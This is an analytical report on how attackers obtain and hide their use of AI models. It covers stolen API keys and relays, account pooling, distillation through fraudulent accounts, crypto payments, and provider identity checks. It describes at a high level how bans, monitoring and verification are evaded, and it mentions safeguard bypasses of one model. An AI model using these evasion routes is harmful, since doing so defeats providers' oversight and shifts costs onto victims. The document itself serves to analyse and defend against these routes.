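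The theft is so expensive because the requests come so fast. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a case with more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 per second. A person can't type that fast, so the thieves were either running automated agents or serving many customers.

In another case, a service sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month while one victim bore almost $1 million of the cost, which would take more than 16,000 of those monthly payments to cover. Sellers can charge so little because they pay almost nothing for the access.

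In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never switched on AI services in its cloud account, so the thieves did. A company that doesn't use AI has no reason to watch its AI spending, so it may learn about the misuse only from the bill.

The criminals who steal access are often not the ones who sell it. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google sees a growing division of labour between groups that break in and groups that run the gateways. In cases Unit 42 investigated, a company accidentally exposed its credentials and attackers had them working in a relay within minutes, leading to nearly $1 million in charges.

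Kirk also mentions a bill of nearly $1 million. Some of these victims may be the same, so the figures can't be added together. They also come from incidents bad enough that someone hired investigators or complained publicly. A typical theft is probably much smaller, like the $25,000 bill that Kirk says one software architect received in April.

Okta examined a collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, which criminals posted on Telegram in August. It contained dozens of working API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens for AI and other technology companies. A session token keeps a browser logged in, so a thief who has one may not need the password or the second login step.

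Other criminals search for AI systems that their owners have left open to the internet. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* counts 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, and links the campaign to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 providers.

### Stolen keys in the hands of attackers

A stolen key gives an attacker free access under somebody else's name. Kirk warns that stolen AI access makes a later attack much harder to trace. An investigator who asks the provider who owned the account will find another victim.

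The hacking tool that Pogorelec describes was designed to run on stolen keys supplied by its buyers, so the keys' owners pay while AI agents scan targets for weaknesses. The seller advertised 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight, the security company that found the advertisement, couldn't verify those numbers, and the seller had reason to inflate them. APT28's malware is better evidence that attackers use stolen credentials, since Google thinks it probably reached its model with stolen tokens.

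The victim's bill can reveal that a key was stolen. When a reseller shares a stolen key with thousands of customers, charges usually spike enough for someone to notice. But an attacker working alone needs far less usage. AISI's attempts to break into a simulated company network with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 each, which could easily go unnoticed in a large company's monthly spending. The stolen keys that make the news are mostly ones that resellers overused, so quieter use by attackers may be underreported.

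Spending limits would help against the large thefts. Willison wants AI companies to offer strict caps that disable a key once its spending reaches a set amount. A cap of $1,000 a day would have prevented nearly all of a $100,000 bill, though it would still allow 11 attempts like AISI's each day.

### State-linked groups that pool accounts

Some attackers have built their own relays. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC5673, a China-linked group that has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, was using freely available software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. A second China-linked group, UNC6201, had tried to use a program that automatically registers premium accounts and then cancels them.

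According to Google, attackers get expensive models cheaply by abusing trials, and they always have another account when a provider bans one. Pooling accounts can also make each account's activity look less unusual.

A private pool is safer for a spy than a commercial relay, because no relay operator can read the prompts. But all the traffic in the pool belongs to one group, with no other customers' traffic to hide it, so a provider that connects two of the accounts may be able to find the rest and see the whole operation. Google identified this activity, which suggests that pooling makes detection harder but doesn't prevent it. Google can't know how many similar pools it has missed.

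### 24,000 accounts used to copy Claude

The largest known use of disguised accounts was for distillation rather than hacking. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

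Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies bought access from commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

The three campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account. A programmer using a coding agent might reach that number in a few weeks, so few of the accounts would have looked unusual on their own.

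Anthropic nevertheless says it identified each company with high confidence. The prompts were repetitive and focused on a few valuable skills. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in sync. Anthropic traced request metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

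Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in making the campaigns look serious. Still, it describes in specific terms how it found the campaigns, and it admits that the resellers replaced accounts as fast as it banned them.

Qian argues that Chinese laboratories are only some of the customers in a much larger market for middlemen. Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House, which issued a similar warning in April, treat middlemen as something the laboratories set up to copy American models. This criticism of their emphasis is fair, although Anthropic states on its page that the laboratories used commercial services with other customers.

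The case shows that a middleman doesn't fully hide a user who sends millions of similar prompts. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic could find an attacker who sends 50 dissimilar ones. The case also links relays to open-weight models, because abilities copied from Claude through disguised accounts can end up in the weights that Moonshot and DeepSeek publish. Anthropic doesn't show how much the copying improved those models.

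### Is it really the model on the label?

We have assumed so far that the buyer gets the advertised model. Researchers have tested this by sending the same questions to relays and official APIs and comparing the answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of their 17 relays in depth. On a medical knowledge test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through each of the relays. The researchers also used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from how it answers a fixed set of questions, and 11 of 24 combinations of relay and model failed the check. When they requested GPT-5 from two of the relays, the answers most resembled those of a GLM model with 9 billion parameters, small enough to run at home.

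The fingerprinting method correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three relays, including on the accounts that produced the poor medical result. That result therefore doesn't show that relays swap models, though people often cite it as proof. The relays may have changed the model's settings or cut its answers short, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. They also found that a failed fingerprint didn't reliably predict a drop in accuracy.

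Two newer audits suggest that the problem is common but far from universal. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 model-relay combinations on six platforms and found that seven didn't behave like the advertised model. Most of the seven were advertised as expensive models, where a swap saves the relay the most money.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave noticeably different answers from the official API for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time, so the link between low prices and poor service is likely but not established. The sample left out relays that have no English website or accept only cryptocurrency, so it probably missed much of the market that Qian describes.

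When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations had changed from passing to failing or vice versa, so a relay that delivers the real model may later stop doing so.

### How much the attacker gains

An attacker who gets the real model through a relay gets nearly all of its uplift. Refusals and classifiers can still block requests, but the threat of a ban is much weaker. This case should worry providers, and the audits suggest it happens often. In Wu and colleagues' study, three of the ten cheapest relays passed the audit for every model tested.

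An attacker who unknowingly gets a small open-weight model has paid for something that was free to download. The relay then adds no marginal uplift beyond saving the attacker the trouble of running the model, and it may waste a good deal of their time. A swap could help an attacker if the substitute refused less, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Under one jailbreak, the relays' versions of Gemini gave less harmful answers than the official one, scoring about 0.67 against 0.90 on a scale where higher means more harmful. Under another, one relay's version of GPT-5-mini scored higher than the official model, but only by 0.04 to 0.02.

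Unreliable relays probably hold back beginners more than experts. A skilled hacker soon finds out whether an exploit works, and can test a relay before trusting it. Fang and colleagues' test costs about $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra once someone has collected reference answers from the official API. A novice asking about biology may be unable to recognise a wrong answer, and could follow it for weeks.

These attackers also have to trust the relay's operator, who can store what they type. Qian reports warnings among Chinese developers about fraud and blackmail based on leaked prompts. An attacker who uses a relay to hide from Anthropic may be leaving a complete record with the operator, who could sell it or give it to the police.

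## What does paying in cryptocurrency change?

A company that accepts cryptocurrency usually learns less about its customers than one that accepts only cards. When an attacker buys API access through a relay, the model's developer never sees how the attacker pays, so the payment method makes little difference to the developer. It matters more to companies that rent out processors, because they don't normally see prompts and have few other clues about who is using their machines.

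### What a seller learns from a card

A customer who pays by card usually gives a name and a billing address. The seller also learns which country the card comes from and can assume the bank that issued it has checked the customer's identity. The company that processes the payment compares it with past fraud and may decline it. The cardholder can later dispute the payment and get the money back from the seller (a chargeback).

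Some companies treat payment as an identity check. Akamai uses a customer's payment method and phone number to verify their identity, according to *Get started*, its guide for new cloud customers. ServerAstra, a small hosting company, checks whether the name, address and country are consistent and whether a chargeback seems likely, as it explains in its *Customer Verification & Crypto Payment Information Policy* (2026).

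Cards also help a provider link accounts belonging to the same person. Most people have only a few cards, so someone who signs up again after a ban may well reuse one. Anthropic used shared payment methods, among other clues, to link the accounts that Chinese AI companies were using to copy Claude.

None of this proves who the customer is. People can buy some prepaid cards with cash, and a stolen card identifies its owner rather than the thief.

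When a customer pays from their own cryptocurrency wallet (the software that controls their addresses), the seller sees only an address and an amount. The payment doesn't include the customer's name, bank or country, has no fraud history from the card companies, and can't be charged back. The customer can also create a new address for every account for free.

Chargebacks also give sellers a financial reason to check their customers, because a seller that accepts a stolen card stands to lose the money. The seller also learns from the dispute that the account was fraudulent. A seller paid in cryptocurrency keeps the money whatever happens and gets no such warning. Even honest buyers have less protection when they pay in cryptocurrency. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow refunds of unused credit within 24 hours of purchase, but never for cryptocurrency payments. According to its *Billing*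 page, the rental company Vast.ai refunds unspent credit bought by card but not credit bought with cryptocurrency.

### What cryptocurrency leaves behind

A cryptocurrency payment stays on the public ledger permanently and is easiest to trace when it leads to an exchange. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reports that investigators can often identify large exchanges' addresses in the public data. They can then ask the exchange who held the account. This doesn't work if the exchange failed to check its customers properly. KuCoin, a large exchange, admitted to this failure in a guilty plea in the United States.

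Many other addresses are effectively anonymous, even to the police. Investigators rely on private firms to label addresses with their owners' names, but these labels are often missing. A prosecutor in Brooklyn told ICIJ that her team regularly traces stolen savings as far as shops in Ukraine that swap cryptocurrency for cash, but often can't go further because the software can't identify the shop.

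These shops rarely ask for identification. At a shop in a Kyiv casino, an ICIJ reporter handed over 1,200 tether, a dollar stablecoin, and received twelve $100 bills. The only personal detail on the form was a Telegram username. Such businesses also sell cryptocurrency for cash, so a person can get stablecoins without giving any exchange their name.

ICIJ's cases mostly involve large sums that somebody had reason to trace. An attacker's $50 payment for model tokens may be easy to trace in principle, but nobody will try unless they already suspect that it paid for something serious.

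Stablecoins are also risky for criminals because the issuer can freeze them. According to a reply in the online discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal for private API payments, the issuer of USDC has frozen funds held in privacy services. Freezing does little to stop someone who buys AI access and uses it the same afternoon. It could hurt a reseller with a large balance, but a reseller can avoid that risk by converting its earnings to bitcoin, which has no issuer.

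### One customer, ten accounts

In the summer of 2026, Okta investigated a reseller that charged between 5% and 15% of the official price for Claude. According to the reseller's website, it could charge so little because it pooled cloud accounts that came with promotional credit and sent each customer's requests through one of them. Amazon, for example, was offering new customers $100 of credit that they could spend on Bedrock, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Okta thinks the reseller probably got its access to Bedrock through fraudulent sign-ups.

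Suppose a customer wants to use $1,000 worth of Claude at official prices, and a reseller charges 10% of that. The customer pays $100 in tether, receives a key, and sends requests to the reseller's server instead of Anthropic's. These requests use up ten accounts with $100 of credit each. The reseller earns $10 per account, so it profits only if opening each one costs less than $10.

If all ten accounts are on Bedrock, AWS sees ten new customers who used their free credit and paid nothing. It may have a card or phone number for each, but those details lead to whoever opened the account. The reseller knows the address the payment came from, can usually see where the requests come from, and can read every prompt. Someone watching the ledger sees $100 in tether move between two addresses and may not know that either is connected to AI.

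If the customer had paid the reseller by card, AWS would still see the same ten accounts and know no more about the customer. But the reseller would probably have the customer's name, and the police could ask its payment processor for a list of everyone who had paid. Pooling accounts therefore already hides the customer from the provider, and paying in cryptocurrency also hides the customer from the reseller and investigators.

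Resellers also have their own reason to prefer cryptocurrency, since a cheated customer can't get the money back. An attacker who pays this way gets more privacy but may not get the access they paid for. Okta describes a seller with a history of cheating customers who charged $40 in tether for an account with an AI video service and falsely promised that it would turn into a paid membership after the free trial.

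None of the measures Okta took against the resellers involved payments. Okta reported the resellers to Anthropic, AWS, Google and Cloudflare, and Cloudflare put a warning page in front of one site. Okta also recommends making it harder to open accounts in bulk and replacing permanent API keys with ones that expire. These steps would hurt a reseller equally whether its customers paid by card or in cryptocurrency.

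The reseller wasn't very large. A configuration mistake exposed its user count, which showed 881 customers, 872 of them active.

### Most relays manage without it

According to Okta, Chinese-language services appear to be more numerous and much larger than the English-language ones it investigated. The Chinese-language services mostly don't depend on cryptocurrency. Qian reports that Chinese relays usually take Alipay or WeChat Pay, which generally require users to verify their identity. So a programmer in Shanghai can pay a relay from an account in their real name without Anthropic knowing who they are.

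The marketplace for stolen access that Pillar Security investigated in January 2026 took both PayPal and cryptocurrency, and sold access at 40 to 60% below the official price. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), an article for the security company Sysdig, mentions the same two payment methods. PayPal collects much more information about its users than a blockchain records, yet the marketplace apparently found enough buyers willing to use PayPal, or enough PayPal accounts in other people's names, to make it worth offering.

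Criminals can also pay the provider directly with a stolen card, as some people who supply relays with accounts do. Until the cardholder or the bank notices the fraud, this may work better than cryptocurrency, because the provider sees a real name, a real bank and a plausible country.

Buyers therefore don't need cryptocurrency to hide from a provider, but it may still matter to the few who have most to fear from the police. A Chinese programmer who wants cheap tokens risks little by using Alipay, especially since Qian says the Chinese government isn't very motivated to stop people like that. Someone planning an attack would leave evidence by paying that way. Some relays accept only cryptocurrency, and Wu and colleagues left them out of their audit, so researchers know less about the part of the market an attacker might prefer.

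### Lawful services that take cryptocurrency

Several lawful companies accept cryptocurrency, so attackers can pay with it without using an illicit seller. These companies ask customers for very different amounts of information.

OpenRouter requires an account for most of its features, and may ask for contact details such as an email address. Customers can buy between $5 and $25,000 of credit at a time. Those who pay with cryptocurrency have to promise that the money isn't the proceeds of a crime, but a criminal can easily make that promise falsely. OpenRouter's terms also allow it to demand more information from a customer, to cut off access to a model when the provider asks, and to tell providers which country a request seems to come from. Coinbase, an American exchange, handles the cryptocurrency payments. Customers' software could once start a purchase directly, but OpenRouter removed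 that option after Coinbase retired the system behind it, and customers now buy credit through a web page.

Venice, an AI service that advertises privacy, asks for less. A customer can connect a wallet, add USDC and send requests with "No API key or account required", as Venice puts it. The customer's software signs a new message for every request to show that it controls the wallet, so Venice can tell which requests came from the same wallet even if it doesn't know who owns it. According to its *Privacy* page, Venice may also keep network addresses, times and token counts, but it doesn't normally store prompts or answers.

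Venice serves open-weight models and also forwards requests to the developers of closed ones. The documentation for OpenClaw, an AI agent that works with Venice, lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the closed models. Venice removes the customer's identity before forwarding a request, so the developer would need Venice's help to ban the customer who sent it.

This is much like what a relay does for its customers, except that Venice does it openly and is a company that a developer or the police can contact. Venice can block a wallet if it learns of misuse, but its most private option makes misuse harder to detect. With some models, customers can encrypt their prompts so that only a sealed-off part of the processor running the model can decrypt them. Venice can't read the prompts it passes on, so it can't check them for misuse.

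Cryptocurrency is also becoming an ordinary way to pay for internet services. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, lists the stablecoin USDC at its checkout beside cards, Apple Pay and Google Pay, according to its *Stablecoin payments* page. A stablecoin payment is therefore a weak warning sign by itself.

### Renting a machine for downloaded weights

Few people would buy a machine that can run a model as large as Kimi K3 for a project that might last a few weeks. In the discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, a participant who had looked into hosting a leading model estimated that it would cost around $50,000. They decided against buying a machine because they wouldn't use it enough before it became outdated. Most attackers would probably rent one for the same reason.

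A rented machine gives attackers nearly as much freedom as owning the hardware, including the ability to run a model stripped of its safeguards. If they use the machine to attack someone, the victim may trace the attack to the rental company and complain. The company can then switch the machine off, but it can tell the police who was responsible only if it knows who rented it.

Payment matters more to a company renting out computing power than to an API provider, whose refusals and classifiers still work on customers it can't identify. The rental company can see little besides the account, the payment, the hours of use and the network address. If the customer signs up with a throwaway email address and pays from an unlabelled wallet, the account and payment become nearly useless as clues.

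Not all rental companies that accept cryptocurrency offer this much privacy. According to Runpod's *Billing overview*, customers must complete "any required KYC verification" before their first cryptocurrency payment, which goes through an outside payment processor. In another guide, Runpod advises customers to open an account with the exchange Crypto.com and pass its identity checks ahead of time, in case their cards stop working. A customer who follows this advice is easier to identify than one who uses a prepaid card, which Runpod also accepts.

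Vast.ai takes cards through one processor and cryptocurrency through two others. Customers must verify an email address before renting a machine, and the minimum deposit is $5. The *Billing* page doesn't mention any identity check by Vast.ai itself, though the payment companies may have their own.

Akash Network, a marketplace where many independent companies rent out computing power, has two versions of its website. Customers of the standard version log in with an email address or a Google or GitHub account, and must provide a card to get $1 of free credit. The card is "For identity verification only", according to Akash Network's *Getting Started* page. In the other version, called Console Air, customers connect a wallet and pay with their own tokens. A person with only a wallet can therefore buy a thousand dollars' worth of computing without the card check required for the free dollar.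 This makes sense if the check is meant to stop people from claiming the free credit many times, but it does nothing to stop a paying customer from misusing the rented machine.

| Service | What a customer can get | What someone paying in cryptocurrency has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Many companies' models | An account, usually with contact details such as an email address |
| Venice | Open-weight models, and closed ones by proxy | A wallet |
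| Runpod | Rented processors | An account, and any identity check the payment processor requires |
| Vast.ai | Rented processors | An account with a verified email address |
| Akash Network, Console Air | Rented processors | A wallet |

These are the requirements at sign-up, and a company may ask for more later. ServerAstra, for instance, says it tries to keep checks light but may ask for identity documents if something looks wrong. It also converts the cryptocurrency it receives into ordinary money through regulated exchanges, and its policy covers the customer information it may need to do so. A seller with ordinary bills, such as electricity, usually has to deal with a regulated business at some point, which puts some limit on how anonymous its customers can be.

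Spending limits also provide some protection. Runpod limits new customers to $80 an hour and raises the limit as they build a history. That would stop an unknown customer from renting hundreds of chips on the first day, but it would still allow $1,920 of computing a day, which is plenty for running a single large model.

### Agents that pay for themselves

AI agents are increasingly customers of these services, and they can pay using a standard called x402. According to Base, a blockchain network started by Coinbase, the agent sends a request and the server replies with a price. The agent's wallet then signs a payment and resends the request, and the server checks the payment and returns the result, all within a few seconds. The agent needs no account with the seller, and no human has to approve the payment.

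Wallets have a security advantage over API keys because a thief who gets into a wallet holding $20 can take only $20. Aquino (2026) points out in *Giving an Agent a Wallet and a Budget* that an agent with a key can spend whatever the key allows. If a thief copies the key to a large company's cloud account, the bill can reach a million dollars. Wider use of small prepaid wallets could therefore make stolen access less profitable, but it would also make paying customers harder to identify.

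Agents also make it easier to replace a banned account. A program can create a new wallet in a fraction of a second, without a phone number or email address. Each wallet still needs funding, and if several are funded from the same source, the ledger shows the connection. A provider that checked for this could ban those wallets together, much as it can ban accounts that share a card. An attacker could fund each wallet from a different source, but that takes more effort.

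Attackers' routine use of cryptocurrency wallets for payment isn't yet well documented. In the 2025 and 2026 cases where investigators could tell how attackers paid, the attackers mostly used stolen credentials or pools of ordinary accounts. A group that already has these has little reason to set up wallets for its agents.

### Why honest customers want anonymous payment

People tell AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems. If they pay by card, the provider can link all of this to their name, and so can anyone who steals the provider's records or gets a court order for them. A participant in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion gives the example of someone who asks a model about a local restaurant and later asks how to overthrow the Iranian government. The two questions together could identify a dissident.

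Other people can't pay by card. Many adults have no bank account, and cards from some countries don't work abroad. Card processors also turn away some lawful businesses, such as those selling adult material, because of the risk of disputes or bad publicity. Runpod recommends cryptocurrency as a backup partly because automated fraud checks sometimes block legitimate card payments, and customers who can't keep paying for a machine may lose their data.

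These are good reasons for some services to accept cryptocurrency, but they support anonymity to different degrees. A person without a working card needs another way to pay and may be happy to show a passport. Only the privacy argument requires that the seller not know who the customer is, and it is weaker for renting a large cluster of processors than for asking a chatbot a medical question.

### Private credits with a penalty for misuse

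Ordinary cryptocurrency gives honest customers less privacy than they might expect, because a provider can still link every request from the same wallet. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, proposes a design that would let a customer deposit money once and make thousands of requests that the provider can't link to the deposit or to each other.

It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The customer's software chooses a secret number and deposits money under a scrambled version of it. With each request, the software proves that it knows the secret behind one of the deposits and that this deposit can cover the request, without revealing which deposit it is.

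The provider can't know in advance how long an answer will be, so each request reserves the highest possible cost, C, and the customer gets a refund for the part that wasn't used. If D is the deposit and R is the total of all refunds so far, the customer can make request number n only if

n × C ≤ D + R

Suppose the deposit is $100 and the highest cost of a request is $5. Without refunds, the customer could make only 20 requests. But one of the proposers says their own requests cost about a cent on average. At that rate, the customer would get back about $4.99 each time and could make about 9,500 requests before the remaining money fell below $5.

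The design also has to stop people from using the same numbered request twice. Each request reveals one point on a straight line, and the customer's secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. One point isn't enough to find the line, but if the customer uses the same number for two different prompts, the provider gets two points on the same line and can work out the secret. For example, the points (2, 13) and (5, 22) lie on a line that rises by 3 for each step to the right, so it crosses the axis at 13 − 6 = 7. Anyone who knows the secret can take the deposit. The real system applies the same idea with very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

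Crapis and Buterin also want to discourage harmful requests. The customer would put down a second deposit, which the provider could destroy if it caught them asking for help with a weapon, for example. The provider couldn't keep the money, so it would gain nothing from false accusations. It could post evidence on the public ledger, where anyone could see how often it imposed the penalty, while the customer would stay anonymous.

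This system fines attackers instead of banning them. If about one jailbreak attempt in 15 succeeds, and the provider notices every failure and destroys $50 each time, a successful attempt costs about $700 in fines. That might deter a curious teenager, but not a state-backed group or a criminal expecting to steal a million dollars. The fines also stop once the attacker finds a prompt that works. Crapis and Buterin don't explain how the system would identify which deposit to destroy when requests are supposed to hide which deposit paid for them.

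Private credits would create a larger safety problem by preventing the provider from looking for patterns across a customer's requests. Relays already make this difficult, but private credits would do so by design and for every customer.

The replies to *ZK API Usage Credits* suggest that the privacy would be far from perfect. A former Hugging Face engineer argues that a provider could link many requests to each other by their length and timing. Another participant notes that the deposit is public, so anyone who can trace it to an exchange account can identify the depositor. If the first request arrives minutes later, it isn't hard to guess who sent it. One of the proposers accepts that customers would also need to hide their network addresses and remove personal details from their prompts, but argues that keeping 20% of a person's requests unlinked from the rest would still be useful.

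Some participants doubt that anyone would use such a system. They argue that people who really need privacy will run a model themselves, and that customer identification rules would prevent OpenAI from accepting anonymous credits. Others would welcome it, and one developer has built a demonstration without the part that limits and punishes misuse. For now, private credits remain an idea and have no effect on attackers.

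### Nobody has measured attackers' payments

Public ledgers should let researchers study this market in a way that card payments don't. A researcher could make a small purchase from each reseller, note the receiving address, and count the other payments to it. Richard Sanders, an American volunteer for Ukraine's national police, does something similar with shops that exchange cryptocurrency for cash. According to ICIJ, Sanders has labelled more than 11,200 addresses this way.

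There seems to be no published blockchain analysis of how much attackers pay for API access to AI models, hosted open-weight models or rented processors, or of what share of that spending is in cryptocurrency. Okta's figure of 881 customers doesn't show how much they paid or what they did with Claude.

Even a good count of payments would need careful interpretation, since most people who buy cheap model tokens want help with ordinary programming. The more useful figure would be the amount that AI resellers and rental companies receive from addresses already linked to crime, such as those that received ransoms. This figure would still miss attackers who pay from addresses with no known link to crime, and everyone who pays by Alipay, PayPal or somebody else's card.

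## Can identity checks keep attackers away from models and rented computing power?

A company can check its customers' identities even when their payments reveal little about them. OpenAI and Anthropic now do this for some customers, and the US government has proposed requiring cloud companies to do it. Identity checks probably make it much more expensive to run thousands of accounts. They do less to stop an attacker who needs only one account, and there seems to be no published measurement of how much misuse they prevent.

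### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI announced an identity check for API customers in April 2025. *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported that organisations would need a government-issued ID to use certain future models. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check verifies the organisation, not its individual users. One employee's ID can therefore give model access to everyone who holds one of the organisation's API keys.

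OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks. For business verification, the customer provides a legal name, an address and often a registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. For identity verification, one person photographs a physical ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI may require either check, or both, before a customer can use certain products, features or models. Customers who fail keep the access they already had, so the checks limit what unidentified customers can use but don't block them from the API entirely.

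OpenAI is stricter about hacking. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme with automated identity checks, in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added higher tiers for people who could show they were defenders. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and organisations, and gives them fewer refusals on some general models. Daybreak Red is for organisations, and includes models OpenAI trained specifically for security work.

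Red access, the second tier, unlocks far more than Blue access, the first. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models helped with advanced tasks such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%. Blue access removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refuses nearly all such requests. A thief would therefore gain much more from a Red account than from a Blue one.

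OpenAI reduces refusals in its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only for Red customers. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and API requests to it must come from an approved network address. OpenAI has approved about 2,000 organisations for Daybreak.

Individuals who want Blue access need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which is a small device that stores a login secret nobody can copy from it. OpenAI gave existing members until October 1, 2026 to get a key.

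### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic's terms barred customers in certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions kept using Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to organisations that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region. A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent company is excluded even if all its staff are in Singapore.

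This rule lets Anthropic close a company's account, but Anthropic first has to find out who owns the company. A passport check on the employee who opened the account wouldn't reveal that.

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during a routine check of the platform, or for other safety and legal reasons. The user needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic hasn't specified which uses trigger the check. Anthropic can still ban users after verifying them, and an earlier version of *Identity verification on Claude* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as one reason.

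Anthropic's closest equivalent to Daybreak is its Cyber Verification Program. Since October it has had three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Individuals can apply.
- Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised break-ins. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people each.
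- Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows up to 25 people.

All three tiers include Claude Mythos models. Applicants for the two higher tiers must also confirm that they run background checks, and an in-house red team must supply evidence of its work, such as security certifications or a redacted test report.

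| Check | What triggers it | What passing unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | An attempt to use certain products, features or models | Those products, features or models, sometimes after further approval |
| Daybreak Blue | An application | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| Daybreak Red | An application from an organisation | Security models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
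| Anthropic's ownership rule | Majority ownership by companies in an unsupported region | Nothing, since the rule only excludes customers |
| Claude identity check | Certain capabilities, platform checks, or safety and legal reasons | The capability, or continued use of the account |
| Cyber Verification Program | An application | Mythos models, and fewer blocks on security work |

### Why Americans lost Claude Fable 5 too

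Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone on June 12, 2026, because of an export control directive. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says only that this was necessary "to ensure compliance". Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, explains that the order had taken effect immediately and that Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

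The difficulty of checking nationality explains why American customers also lost access, but not why the government issued the order. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government didn't publish the order or its reasons, so the public has had to rely mainly on Anthropic's description. The article identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis and calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

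Anthropic's April identity checks couldn't have established the nationality of everyone using its models. They covered only some users, and Anthropic accepts driver's licences, which US states issue to many foreign residents. Business accounts are harder still, because checking every account holder's passport wouldn't show the nationality of everyone using the account. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that companies might have to control access by foreign employees and contractors, including indirect access through internal tools that automatically pass requests to the model.

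Access was easier to restore for a small group of known customers. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted all the controls four days later, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. 9to5Mac reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 then returned to users worldwide because of changes to its safeguards and Anthropic's promises, with no general check of nationality.

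Even a perfect nationality check might not have protected much. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that they could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order kept foreigners from using capabilities that a Chinese company already offered.

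### Checking people who rent computing power

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for cloud companies covers only customers who rent enough computing power to develop leading AI models. The companies would identify these customers, keep records and report any who seemed high-risk. They saw an advantage over restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that the government could adjust as technology changed, so that ordinary customers wouldn't have to go through the checks.

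The threshold would also exempt most people who use models for attacks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. A rented machine with eight B300 chips, enough to run Kimi K3, would need more than a century to do that much work at the usual precision for training. Egan and Heim designed their scheme to detect the development of dangerous models, and it would miss someone who rents a single machine to run a downloaded one.

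A rule proposed by the US Department of Commerce (2024) would reach more people. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have to verify the identity of any foreign person who opens or keeps an account. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would also require foreign resellers of American services to check their customers, let Commerce restrict access for particular foreigners or countries, and require companies to report foreign customers they knew to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

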